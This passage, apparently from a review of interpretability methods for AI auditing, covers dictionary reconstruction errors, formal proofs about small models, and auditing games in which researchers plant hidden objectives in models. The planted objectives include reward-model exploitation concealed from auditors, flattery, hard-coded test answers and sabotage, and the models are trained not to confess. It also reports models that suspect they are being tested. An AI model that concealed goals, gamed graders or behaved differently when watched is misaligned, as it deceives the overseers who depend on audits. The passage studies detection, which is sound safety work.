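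The predictable part suggests that an SAE misses whole groups of directions, some of which a larger dictionary might learn. The remainder is more worrying because, in the middle layers and at a fixed sparsity, its size stayed about the same as dictionaries grew. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on the remainder reconstructed its data less well and learned features that were harder to interpret. A slower method of choosing codes reduced the remainder only slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder is not harmless noise.

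Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor who has the activations can compute the error on every token and flag the worst cases, but a larger SAE may not explain them. Training on a narrower subject might help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that a linear map could predict less of that error.

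The usual summary of reconstruction quality, the share of variance explained, can hide most of this error. Many models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. As a result, a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in a layer. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so if its share of the variance is w, then

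unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they compared, SAEs with 64 active features left 12% to 33% of that variance unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside that direction by a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models tested.

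The problem also appears in published dictionaries, though less severely. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Delisle and Tan found that, in this collection, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the overall unexplained share. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the SAEs to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original after substitution. This should make those SAEs better stand-ins for the model, but it also makes the substitution test easier to pass, because they were trained on something very close to it.

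### Deleting a single feature

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a feature by setting the feature's weight in the code to zero and measuring how much the loss rises compared with the full reconstruction. In GPT-2, deleting one feature can raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 17%. That increase may come from how the dictionary happened to divide up the activation rather than from the feature's importance to the model.

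Suppose an activation is (10, 0). A dictionary with the feature (1, 0) can represent it with a weight of 10. Another dictionary might use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a weight of 6.25. The second coordinates cancel, so the reconstruction is just as good. Deleting the first of these two features leaves (5, −3.75). The model then receives a large value in the second coordinate, which was zero in the original activation, and its predictions may get much worse even if it never uses the deleted feature's direction as a unit.

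Delisle and Tan found that SAEs do this with massive activations. Several features together rebuild the dominant direction, and the set of features differs between training runs. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models, they also deleted only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature, which is expected if the damage came from broken cancellation.

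Gemma 2 did not have this problem, and one remedy for models that do is a penalty on the sum of the weights. In the example, this penalty favours the single feature, with a total weight of 10, over the pair, with 12.5. For GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of top features found again in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. An auditor who ranks features by the damage from deleting them should first check whether one direction dominates the layer.

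A deletion that has no effect is ambiguous too. If two features carry the same information and the next layer needs only one, deleting either has no effect, although the model uses both. Deletion alone also cannot confirm a label. A large rise in loss shows that later layers depend on the deleted direction in some way, but a feature labelled "French" should specifically affect French. Editing a feature and checking for the predicted change is a better test, provided that random directions do worse on it. The partly random dictionaries described earlier did not always do worse.

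### Shorter proofs from a better understanding of the model

All these tests use a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover every input in a stated set and need not rely on a dictionary. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of how a model works to shorten a proof of its accuracy.

The study used 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and 32 dimensions. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test them all. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

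The models solve the task in two steps. First, the attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so the largest number dominates. It then copies the number it attends to most.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from the model's weights, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken idea about how the model works can therefore make the number too low but never too high. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

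| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 3 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out an average | 2 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |
| Approximate one component, with a crude error bound | 2 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

The second proof requires checking only inputs with at most three different numbers. Because attention forms a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can show that the model is correct on the input 5, 9, 40, 12, for example, if it is correct on the related inputs that contain only 40, 12 and 5 and on those that contain only 40, 12 and 9. If it fails on any of these related inputs, they count the original as a failure, even though the model may get it right.

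The third proof avoids going through all combinations of three numbers by bounding parts of the calculation separately. This weakens the bound because the worst cases for two parts may not be able to occur together. For example, if we bound the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) by minimising f and g separately, y can take different values in f and g, which is impossible for a real input. If g depends mostly on y, moving its average over z into the first part keeps most of the dependence on y together. This step raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length. Gross and colleagues knew where to apply it because they knew which components barely vary.

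A more accurate explanation also gave tighter bounds. Some of the proofs treat the model's attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to. On average, this dependence on size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the scores. Proofs of the same length generally gave tighter bounds for models in which the size pattern was more dominant.

The attempt to go further failed because of small errors with no known structure. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, each close to a simple pattern. Approximating each matrix separately would be faster, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed only trivial accuracy. Similarly, the coherence certificate is too cautious because it must allow for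 all overlaps adding up.

Even the 95.3% bound leaves up to 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and a hidden behaviour could be triggered by just one of them. To rule out such a behaviour, an audit needs a proof that covers every input in the relevant set.

### Guarantees for circuits, heads and dictionaries

The models used for the maximum task have no feedforward layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) took the next step by giving a formal account of such a layer in networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. Other researchers have since turned to narrower guarantees, proving statements about part of a model only for inputs close to a chosen example.

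Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this to circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to produce a behaviour on their own. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input and compare their outputs with a verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. The verifier accepts the circuit if the two outputs cannot differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in the range. Their search starts with the whole network and removes components one by one as long as the verifier accepts what is left.

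On an image classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset, circuits found by testing samples took 0.2 seconds each to find, but only 46.5% of them stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. All the verified circuits did, but they averaged 19 components instead of 16 and took about 50 minutes each. On a runway-image dataset, only 9.5% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance. The verified circuits were hardly larger, so the main drawback of verification was the computing time.

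The certified ranges are very small for language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier research had described as detecting repeated words. For slight changes to the input vectors, they could certify that one head kept attending to the same token in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence. Even changes two to four times as large are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified range does not include changing a single word. Their results for deeper layers also rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor, so these results are strong evidence rather than strict proofs.

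Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to the problem of checking a dictionary. They first show how much a small change to the text can alter an auditor's reading. In GPT-2, only about 11 of the 20 most active SAE features, averaged over layers, remained after an attack replaced one word with a synonym, and about 5 remained after a language model rephrased the sentence. Gemma 2 2B was more stable, keeping about 17 after the synonym attack and 14 after the rephrasing. In one example, the top features changed from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, although the request meant the same.

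Ladner and Althoff then take a continuous set of activations surrounding those of the paraphrases and prove that, for every activation in the set, no coordinate of its reconstruction is off by more than a limit δ. This guarantees completeness whether or not the codes are unique. For an early layer of GPT-2, δ was below 1, about as much as the paraphrases change the activation. In later layers, δ was much higher. Attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's overestimation of the error doesn't explain the increase.

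Retraining an SAE with the verifier in the loop cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in place. That may reflect the model more than the SAE, since replacing a single word changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. To prove anything about the whole model, the set of activations at each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer can produce. At the reported layer, the set was about five times too small.

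A developer can instead build a model that is easier to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started with a model the size of GPT-2, replaced operations that solvers handle badly, and swapped an attention head for a short program. A solver proved in 67 seconds that the resulting circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, is correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. For a closely related task with brackets, no exact circuit used fewer than all 144 attention heads. Somani states that the proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original.

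| Work | Largest model | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One layer, 32 dimensions | Accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Agreement between circuit and model near chosen images |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Where a head attends, for tiny changes to the input |
| Ladner and Althoff | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Dictionary error at one layer, near chosen sentences |
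| Somani | Rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 small | One circuit on 1,280 prompts |

The guarantee gets narrower as the models get larger, and only the smallest model has a proof about its behaviour on all inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proofs of accuracy and verified circuits are still limited to small models.

### The cost of asking for the smallest circuit

A proved circuit can still be one of several, just as an activation can have two codes. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network combines the outputs of six components with "exclusive or", so that two equal outputs cancel, and it always returns x₂. One component computes x₂ by itself, so it is a complete circuit. Two other components, which compute x₁ and "x₁ exclusive or x₂", also combine to give x₂ on every input, so they form a second circuit.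 The two circuits share no components, and each fails if any of its components is removed. An auditor could prove either circuit correct and still not know which one describes the network.

Looking for the smallest circuit would settle some of these cases, but the computation needed depends heavily on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with 1,000 components, a binary search can find a circuit with at least one indispensable component in about 10 verifier calls. Ensuring that no single component can be removed can take up to a million calls, and even then, removing two at once might leave a working circuit. Finding the smallest circuit leads to an NP-complete problem, although Hadad and colleagues sometimes found it, or came close, on their small networks.

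Related questions about inputs are harder still. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study whether a few input variables are enough to fix a network's decision with a given probability. Even checking a proposed set of variables means counting how many settings of the others leave the decision unchanged. The problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which most researchers believe is much larger than NP. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest set reasonably well.

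*Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that, for a broad range of questions about explaining neural networks, considering only realistic inputs leaves the problem in the same complexity class, even though explanations then don't need to cover nonsense inputs. Like the hardness results for dictionaries, these theorems concern worst-case networks and do not show that any particular model is hard to explain.

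### Whether short proofs exist for large models

AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, and Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to formalise their theorems in Lean. Such systems make proofs much easier to find. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies for one toy task, and an AI system could try many more, including new explanations of how the model works. An auditor wouldn't need to trust the system that found the proof, or the developer who ran it, because a proof checker can verify the argument and anyone with the weights can rerun the program.

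But a better search can find a short proof only if one exists. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A usable proof has to handle almost all of them in large groups, which works only if something in the weights makes the model behave the same way across each group. If a model is reliable only because thousands of small errors happen not to reinforce each other, there may be no short proof of its reliability, however capable the system searching for one. Similarly, most random matrices have the restricted isometry property (RIP) at moderate orders, but nobody knows an efficient way to certify it.

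The evidence so far does not settle which situation large models are in. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation a human could understand for why errors do not build up. A proof can be valid without being understandable, though, and an AI system might find regularities that people would never recognise. Such a proof could show that a model behaves well on a set of inputs without helping an auditor understand why.

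Training models so that short proofs exist seems more promising. Ladner and Althoff got a far tighter guarantee by retraining the SAE, and Somani got an exact one by rebuilding the model. Somani's model performed slightly worse than an ordinary model of the same size, with a loss on web text of 3.21 compared with 3.13. Somani's result covers one circuit in a model that is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the approach works for a model people would want to use.

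The alternative is to give up certainty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the maximum task, now proposes heuristic explanations instead of proofs. Gross and colleagues also suggest guarantees for the typical case, which would not have to assume that all errors combine in the worst way. These could scale much better, but relying on the typical case is risky when an auditor is looking for something deliberately hidden. With a backdoor, for example, someone has arranged for small effects to line up on a particular input.

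A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. "Returns the largest of four numbers" is exact, but there is no exact definition of concealing information or recognising a test. An auditor can use something measurable instead, such as the model's answers to a fixed list of prompts, but the guarantee then covers only those prompts. The quotation-mark circuit is proved correct on 1,280 prompts, and Somani's solver found a counterexample outside them.

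## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how often auditors notice particular cases of concealment without defining concealment exactly. They train a model to have a hidden habit or goal, then see whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it. They call the model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game. The game tests the whole audit, including any follow-up questions to the model, so a dictionary can help an auditor win even if its codes are not unique.

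### A model that exploits its grader

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). The paper's model does whatever it predicts would score highly with a reward model, an automatic grader that developers use in training to rate a chatbot's answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The first stage of training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Noticing one resulting behaviour, such as adding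 chocolate to an omelette recipe, is not enough for an auditor to win, because the auditor has to find the common cause.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. SAE features were among the tools that helped. Human teams can attempt the audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents instead. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. If runs were independent, at least one of ten agents would succeed 75% of the time, but in a real audit somebody would still have to recognise which report was right.

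How much the SAE helped depended on its training data. Bricken and colleagues found that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text. When they repeated the game with an SAE trained only on generic data, it did not reliably help in any set-up. That SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself, which was the behaviour the agents needed to find.

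Ordinary text search did better. Agents who could search the first-stage training data often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents who could also search the second-stage data did worse because they mostly searched that instead. Search works well in this game because the researchers planted the objective by writing documents about it, whereas a fault that emerges by accident may have no such documents.

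### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, for example, and another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that show it and in others with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The four combinations of training for each behaviour give 56 models.

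The auditor is an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The models and the agent are public, so anyone with the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model can repeat part of the study.

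| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. In text completion, for instance, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, where its training to keep a secret may not apply. A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

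SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. In one favourable case, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 without. With each of three other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 attempts. In another case, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a clue that the model hard-codes the answers to tests. The agent did not use this clue. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead, and missed the behaviour.

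The dictionary may also have been unsuitable because it came from a public SAE for the original Llama model, without the planted behaviours. If planting a behaviour created a new direction in the activations, the dictionary might not contain a feature for it.

Some of the benchmark's models may also not reliably show the behaviours planted in them. *AuditBench* includes a second set of models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. Only seven passed. Missing a behaviour that a model hardly shows is not much of a mistake by the auditor. The figures in the table come from the Llama models, which may not have the same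 problem.

Later tools have raised the scores. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model report what it has learned to do. With this addition, 50 of the 56 models (89%) stated their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. This figure is not a detection rate, because a model that states the truth in one answer out of 20 counts as a success, and an auditor would have to pick out that answer from the other 19.

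### How planting affects detection

How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily auditors find it. Averaged over all tools, the agent in *AuditBench* succeeded on 51.3% of attempts when the models had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but on only 22.2% when they had learned from example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest type of model, while no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest type.

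Some of this difference might come from how strongly the models show their behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for that in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted each of seven training methods so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. Four tools for reading or steering activations still gave very different results depending on the training method, and no method's quirks were consistently the easiest to detect.

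Most methods add the quirk after ordinary training has finished. Szablewski and colleagues also tried altering part of the data in one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how an accidental fault would arise. The resulting quirks were often harder to find. Quirks learned from another model's answers were generally much harder still. SAEs gave so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

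These results suggest that auditing games overstate how well interpretability tools would find natural faults. But the models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault would usually lack that training. Some natural faults are also easy to notice but hard to explain.

### Activations translated into text

An SAE describes an activation as a list of features, which somebody then has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes the activation in a few short paragraphs instead. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of h. Training rewards descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, the same reconstruction loss that an SAE uses. The NLAs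 in the study explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gives the descriptions a readable style, and then penalise large departures from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences, because translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

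Many of the descriptions contained false statements, and more training did not make these rarer. In one example, the model processed a text about Korean history, and the NLA's description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Statements were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual statements.

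All of these checks concern statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up, but the text can't confirm a statement that the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not contain, so they treat its descriptions as leads and look for other evidence.

Researchers used NLA descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian answer, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the descriptions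 were useful whether or not every sentence in them was accurate.

In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, and got the same result. Nobody has verified that the dictionary used for the graph is faithful, but the agreement is still some evidence, because two such different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

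It is harder to corroborate that a model suspects it is being tested, because there is no document to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this suspicion and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed as expected. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use, and became more common when the researchers steered the activations towards a representation of being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs, although several of those differences were within the noise.

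Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that a model suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These percentages depend on the counting rule. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens and count a transcript if any description mentions a test. If tokens were independent, a 26% rate would require a mention at only about 0.6% of them. The measure can also be too low, as in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. The measure is better suited to comparing two situations than to estimating how often a model is suspicious.

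NLAs provide some evidence for the use claim. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem and added the resulting difference to the activation, the rhyme changed about half the time. The evidence on completeness is worse. NLAs miss between 20% and 40% of the variance, and the descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer of the reward-model organism did not mention reward models. The descriptions are also not unique, because the verbaliser samples its words at random and can describe the same activation differently each time.

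In the reward-model game, agents with an NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Anthropic reports a rate below 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have recognised the odd recipe and drawn the study from those weights rather than from the activation. That possibility makes little difference to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it could undermine a claim about what the model represented at a particular moment.

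The method takes a lot of compute. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, not counting the preparatory stage. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Outsiders can use the published NLAs for open models, but only Anthropic can run one on Claude's activations.

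### Reading the model's own neurons

In November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that auditors may not need a learned dictionary. They read the neurons in the model's feedforward layers directly. Each neuron computes a number a and adds a times a fixed vector w to the activation, so the layer as a whole adds

Σ aᵢwᵢ.

This looks like a dictionary code, with the vectors as features and the numbers as weights. The model computes the weights, so an auditor can record them instead of inferring them from the sum. There are usually more neurons than dimensions (3,072 and 768 in each layer of Pythia-160M), so other weights could produce the same sum, but this doesn't matter when the actual weights are recorded. A second training run is also unnecessary, because two auditors who run the same model on the same text will read the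 same numbers.

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and others misread the classic examples. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction, positive or negative. He cautions that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the activation and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

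Completeness remains to be tested. Reading every neuron would account for everything the feedforward layers add, but not for the attention layers, and there are too many neurons for anyone to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. As with substitution tests, this is an average over text, so a rare behaviour could depend on the activations they removed. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to the fact.

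The use claim is partly easier to establish for a neuron, because a neuron is a working part of the model and its direct contribution is known exactly. The neuron's label can still be wrong. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. Auditors can also give a neuron different labels even when their numbers are identical.

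Tigges and colleagues tested their labels in several ways. In a fairly easy test, a language model using the labels was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its label. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. It reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The comparison requires a version of the model without the hidden behaviour. A developer may have one among its saved checkpoints, but an outside auditor often has only the finished model.

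### What a detection rate supports

Suppose an audit finds 90% of planted faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. The chance that a model that passes is faulty then depends on how common the fault is among the models audited. If 10 of 1,000 models have the fault, the audit passes one of them along with 891 sound models, so about 0.1% of the models that pass are faulty. If 500 of 1,000 have it, the audit passes 50 of them and 450 sound models, so 10% of those that pass are faulty.

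In general, with a prior probability p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

P(fault | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The detection rate d must be the rate for natural faults, but auditing games measure the rate for planted ones. Suppose the audit finds 90% of the natural faults that resemble the planted ones and 20% of the others. A drop from 90% to 20% is plausible, given how far the results in *AuditBench* fell from one type of training to another. If half of all natural faults resemble the planted ones, d is 55%.

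| Natural faults that resemble planted ones | Fault after a pass, prior 1% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (d = 90%) | 0.1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Half (d = 55%) | 0.5% | 11% | 33% |
| None (d = 20%) | 0.9% | 18% | 47% |

A pass multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − d)/(1 − f). This factor is 1/9 in the top row, 1/2 in the middle row and about 0.9 in the bottom row, so we learn almost nothing from a pass there. An auditor can report the factor without settling the prior, which people may disagree about widely. At the NLA agents' success rate in the reward-model game, the factor would be about 0.87 even if they never raised a false alarm, and a pass would reduce a prior of 20% only to about 18%.

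With a prior of 1%, the audit in the top row flags 9 faulty models and 99 sound ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. A false alarm is less of a problem than a false pass, because the auditor can go on to test the behaviour that was flagged.

Games also measure d imprecisely. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and the four versions of each behaviour are not independent trials. An audit that found 13 of the 14 behaviours would have a success rate of 93%, but the true rate could be as low as about 70%, at 95% confidence. Even this calculation assumes that the behaviours are a random sample of possible faults, but researchers chose them from the faults they had thought of.

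*AuditBench* also does not measure f, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Audits need to be tested on models with nothing to find, just as spot checks need random baselines. Anthropic ran a blind test with three models trained to sabotage its work and two benign ones. The test is a useful check of the procedure but too small to estimate error rates. An auditor who cleared both benign models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. The sabotaging models were also not trained to evade detection.

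A developer could test audits on faults that weren't planted by keeping old versions of its models. When someone discovers a fault, a new team that hasn't been told about it could audit the version that had it. The early Opus 4.6 versions that answered in Russian would be suitable. These tests would still leave out any fault that nobody has noticed.

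## Interpretability evidence in a real safety argument

Audit results matter when someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Developers have begun to publish their reasons for such decisions as safety cases. Anthropic published an argument of this kind about misalignment in August 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it in October.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

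Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and railways. Each safety case has a main claim, for example that a signalling system will never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. Engineers break this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test report, a calculation or a proof to support it directly. They also give arguments for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A reviewer can therefore object that the evidence is poor, or that the claim would not follow even if the evidence were perfect.

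*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument for AI. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For very capable systems, the developer might also rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. Evidence from inside the model seems most important for the third kind, because a capable model might behave well only when it expects to be watched. An argument from inability can rely mostly on tests of what the model can do.

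### A safety case built on a silent feature

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model did not deliberately deceive its staff in July, and the evidence is that a dictionary feature labelled "deception" was never active. This argument needs at least six premises.

| Premise | Claim about the dictionary |
|---|---|
| The developer recorded the activations for everything the model did in July. | None |
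| Deliberate deception always leaves a trace in the layer that the dictionary covers. | None |
| The dictionary captures that trace and does not leave it in the reconstruction error. | Completeness |
| A second training run would not have found another deception feature that this dictionary lacks. | Reproducibility |
| No equally good code for the same activations would have included the deception feature. | Uniqueness |
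| The feature is active whenever the model is planning to deceive, and the model uses it for that. | Use |

Even a perfect dictionary cannot establish the first two premises, because the model might represent its plan in another layer, or the developer might not have recorded the relevant conversation.

If the developer is 90% confident in each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 53%. A reviewer who started with a 10% probability of deception should then lower it only to about 5% when the feature stays inactive. This assumes that deception would certainly have activated the feature if all six premises hold, and that its inactivity is not evidence either way if any of them fails.

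A developer could avoid some of these premises by measuring how often the feature misses real deception. If the feature caught 990 of 1,000 representative cases, nobody would need to know whether the dictionary's codes are unique. But the developer would need a large collection of cases in which the model actually deceived someone, including kinds of deception nobody has noticed yet, and is making claims about the dictionary to avoid needing that collection.

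In practice, the feature would also activate on harmless requests, such as writing a crime novel or summarising a fraud trial. If it were active on one token in 100,000, a model that processes a billion tokens a day would produce 10,000 alarms a day. A person or another model would have to decide whether each was harmless, so the safety case would also depend on the quality of those decisions.

### Using the dictionary only to find problems

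Suppose an auditor uses the same feature to choose 100 transcripts to read. In one, the model writes to a user that it has run a set of tests, but the computer's logs show that it has not. The transcript and the logs establish the problem, so the finding would be valid even if the dictionary gave two codes for every activation, changed completely on retraining and missed half of what the model represents.

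For this purpose, the feature only has to find bad transcripts more efficiently than a simpler method, which is easy to measure. If the 100 transcripts chosen using the feature contain eight false statements and 100 chosen by a simple text search contain two, the feature was worth using. The auditor needs the use claim only to say that this feature made the model lie. It is much easier to demonstrate a problem than its absence, just as it is easier to show that a dictionary has a low spark than to rule that out.

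The two kinds of argument are easy to confuse when a search finds nothing. A developer who uses a dictionary to look for deception might report that "interpretability tools found no evidence of deception". This accurately describes the search, but it is a reason to trust the model only if the same six premises hold as in the argument from a silent feature.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

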